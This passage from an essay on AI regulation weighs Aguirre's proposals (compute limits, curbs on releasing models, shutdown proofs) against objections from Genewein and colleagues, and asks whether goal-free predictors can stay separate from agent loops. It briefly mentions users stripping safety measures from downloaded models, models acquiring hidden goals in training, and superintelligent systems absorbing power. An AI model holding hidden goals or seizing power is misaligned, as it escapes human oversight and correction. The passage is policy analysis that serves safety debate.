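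Enforcement is harder. Aguirre argues that governments could verify limits on computing power because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Such limits could plausibly control the training of very large models, but they would do little to stop someone from adding a loop to an existing model, which takes hardly any extra computing power. Aguirre would therefore also restrict the public release of powerful models, since users with a copy can remove its safety measures.

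*Pandora's Toolbox* suggests a further difficulty. It describes an agent that runs one program and, if that program ever stops, runs a second, harmful one. The agent is unsafe if and only if the first program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop, so no test can correctly sort every possible agent into safe and unsafe. But a regulator doesn't need such a test. Aguirre wants developers to give a probability of failure and justify it, and ideally to prove that people can shut the system down. A regulator could refuse any agent without this evidence, though that would mean rejecting some safe ones.

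Competition between countries may be the largest obstacle. Genewein and colleagues warn that development could move to places with weaker rules, and they consider harmonised international standards hard to reach and perhaps unrealistic. Aguirre replies that superintelligent systems would absorb power instead of giving it to the countries that built them, so a race would only determine which country loses power first. This gives governments a reason to agree on standards only if they share his view of the danger, and each would still need to check that the others were complying.

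Rules would also delay benefits. Genewein and colleagues report the argument that slower progress could hold back medicine, climate science and the economy. Aguirre expects people with good tools to achieve almost everything they want from AI, but concedes that cures for many diseases would take longer. He thinks waiting is still better, because people can build AGI later if they find a safe way, whereas they may be unable to reverse a disaster. His argument is persuasive if the chance of disaster is substantial and the delay is short, but less so to someone with a fatal illness, who can't benefit later. Aguirre also doesn't know how long a safe method would take.

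### Whether a temporary separation is worth having

If most predictors end up inside agents, we will learn little about the systems most people use from evidence that a predictor is safe by itself. But it matters whether the goals come from the predictor or from the loop. Someone has to write the loop, choose the goal and connect the system to a bank account or a booking site. The law can hold that person responsible, and an investigator can read the goal. If training for general ability also produced hidden goals, as Soares expects, a rule about loops would come too late, because the model would already have those goals by the end of training.

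Even a predictor that stayed separate for only a few years could be useful. Companies could use it as a guardrail, which Bengio hopes would gain time for more ambitious work, and researchers could use it to study how to build better agents. Neither use requires every predictor to stay without goals.

How long the separation lasts will depend largely on who has the predictor. If a few institutions keep it on their own computers, they can refuse to connect it to anything and watch for users who send it long series of questions about what to do next. A determined user could still carry out each answer by hand and report the result, but only at human speed. Once anyone can download the predictor, each user will decide whether to maintain the separation.
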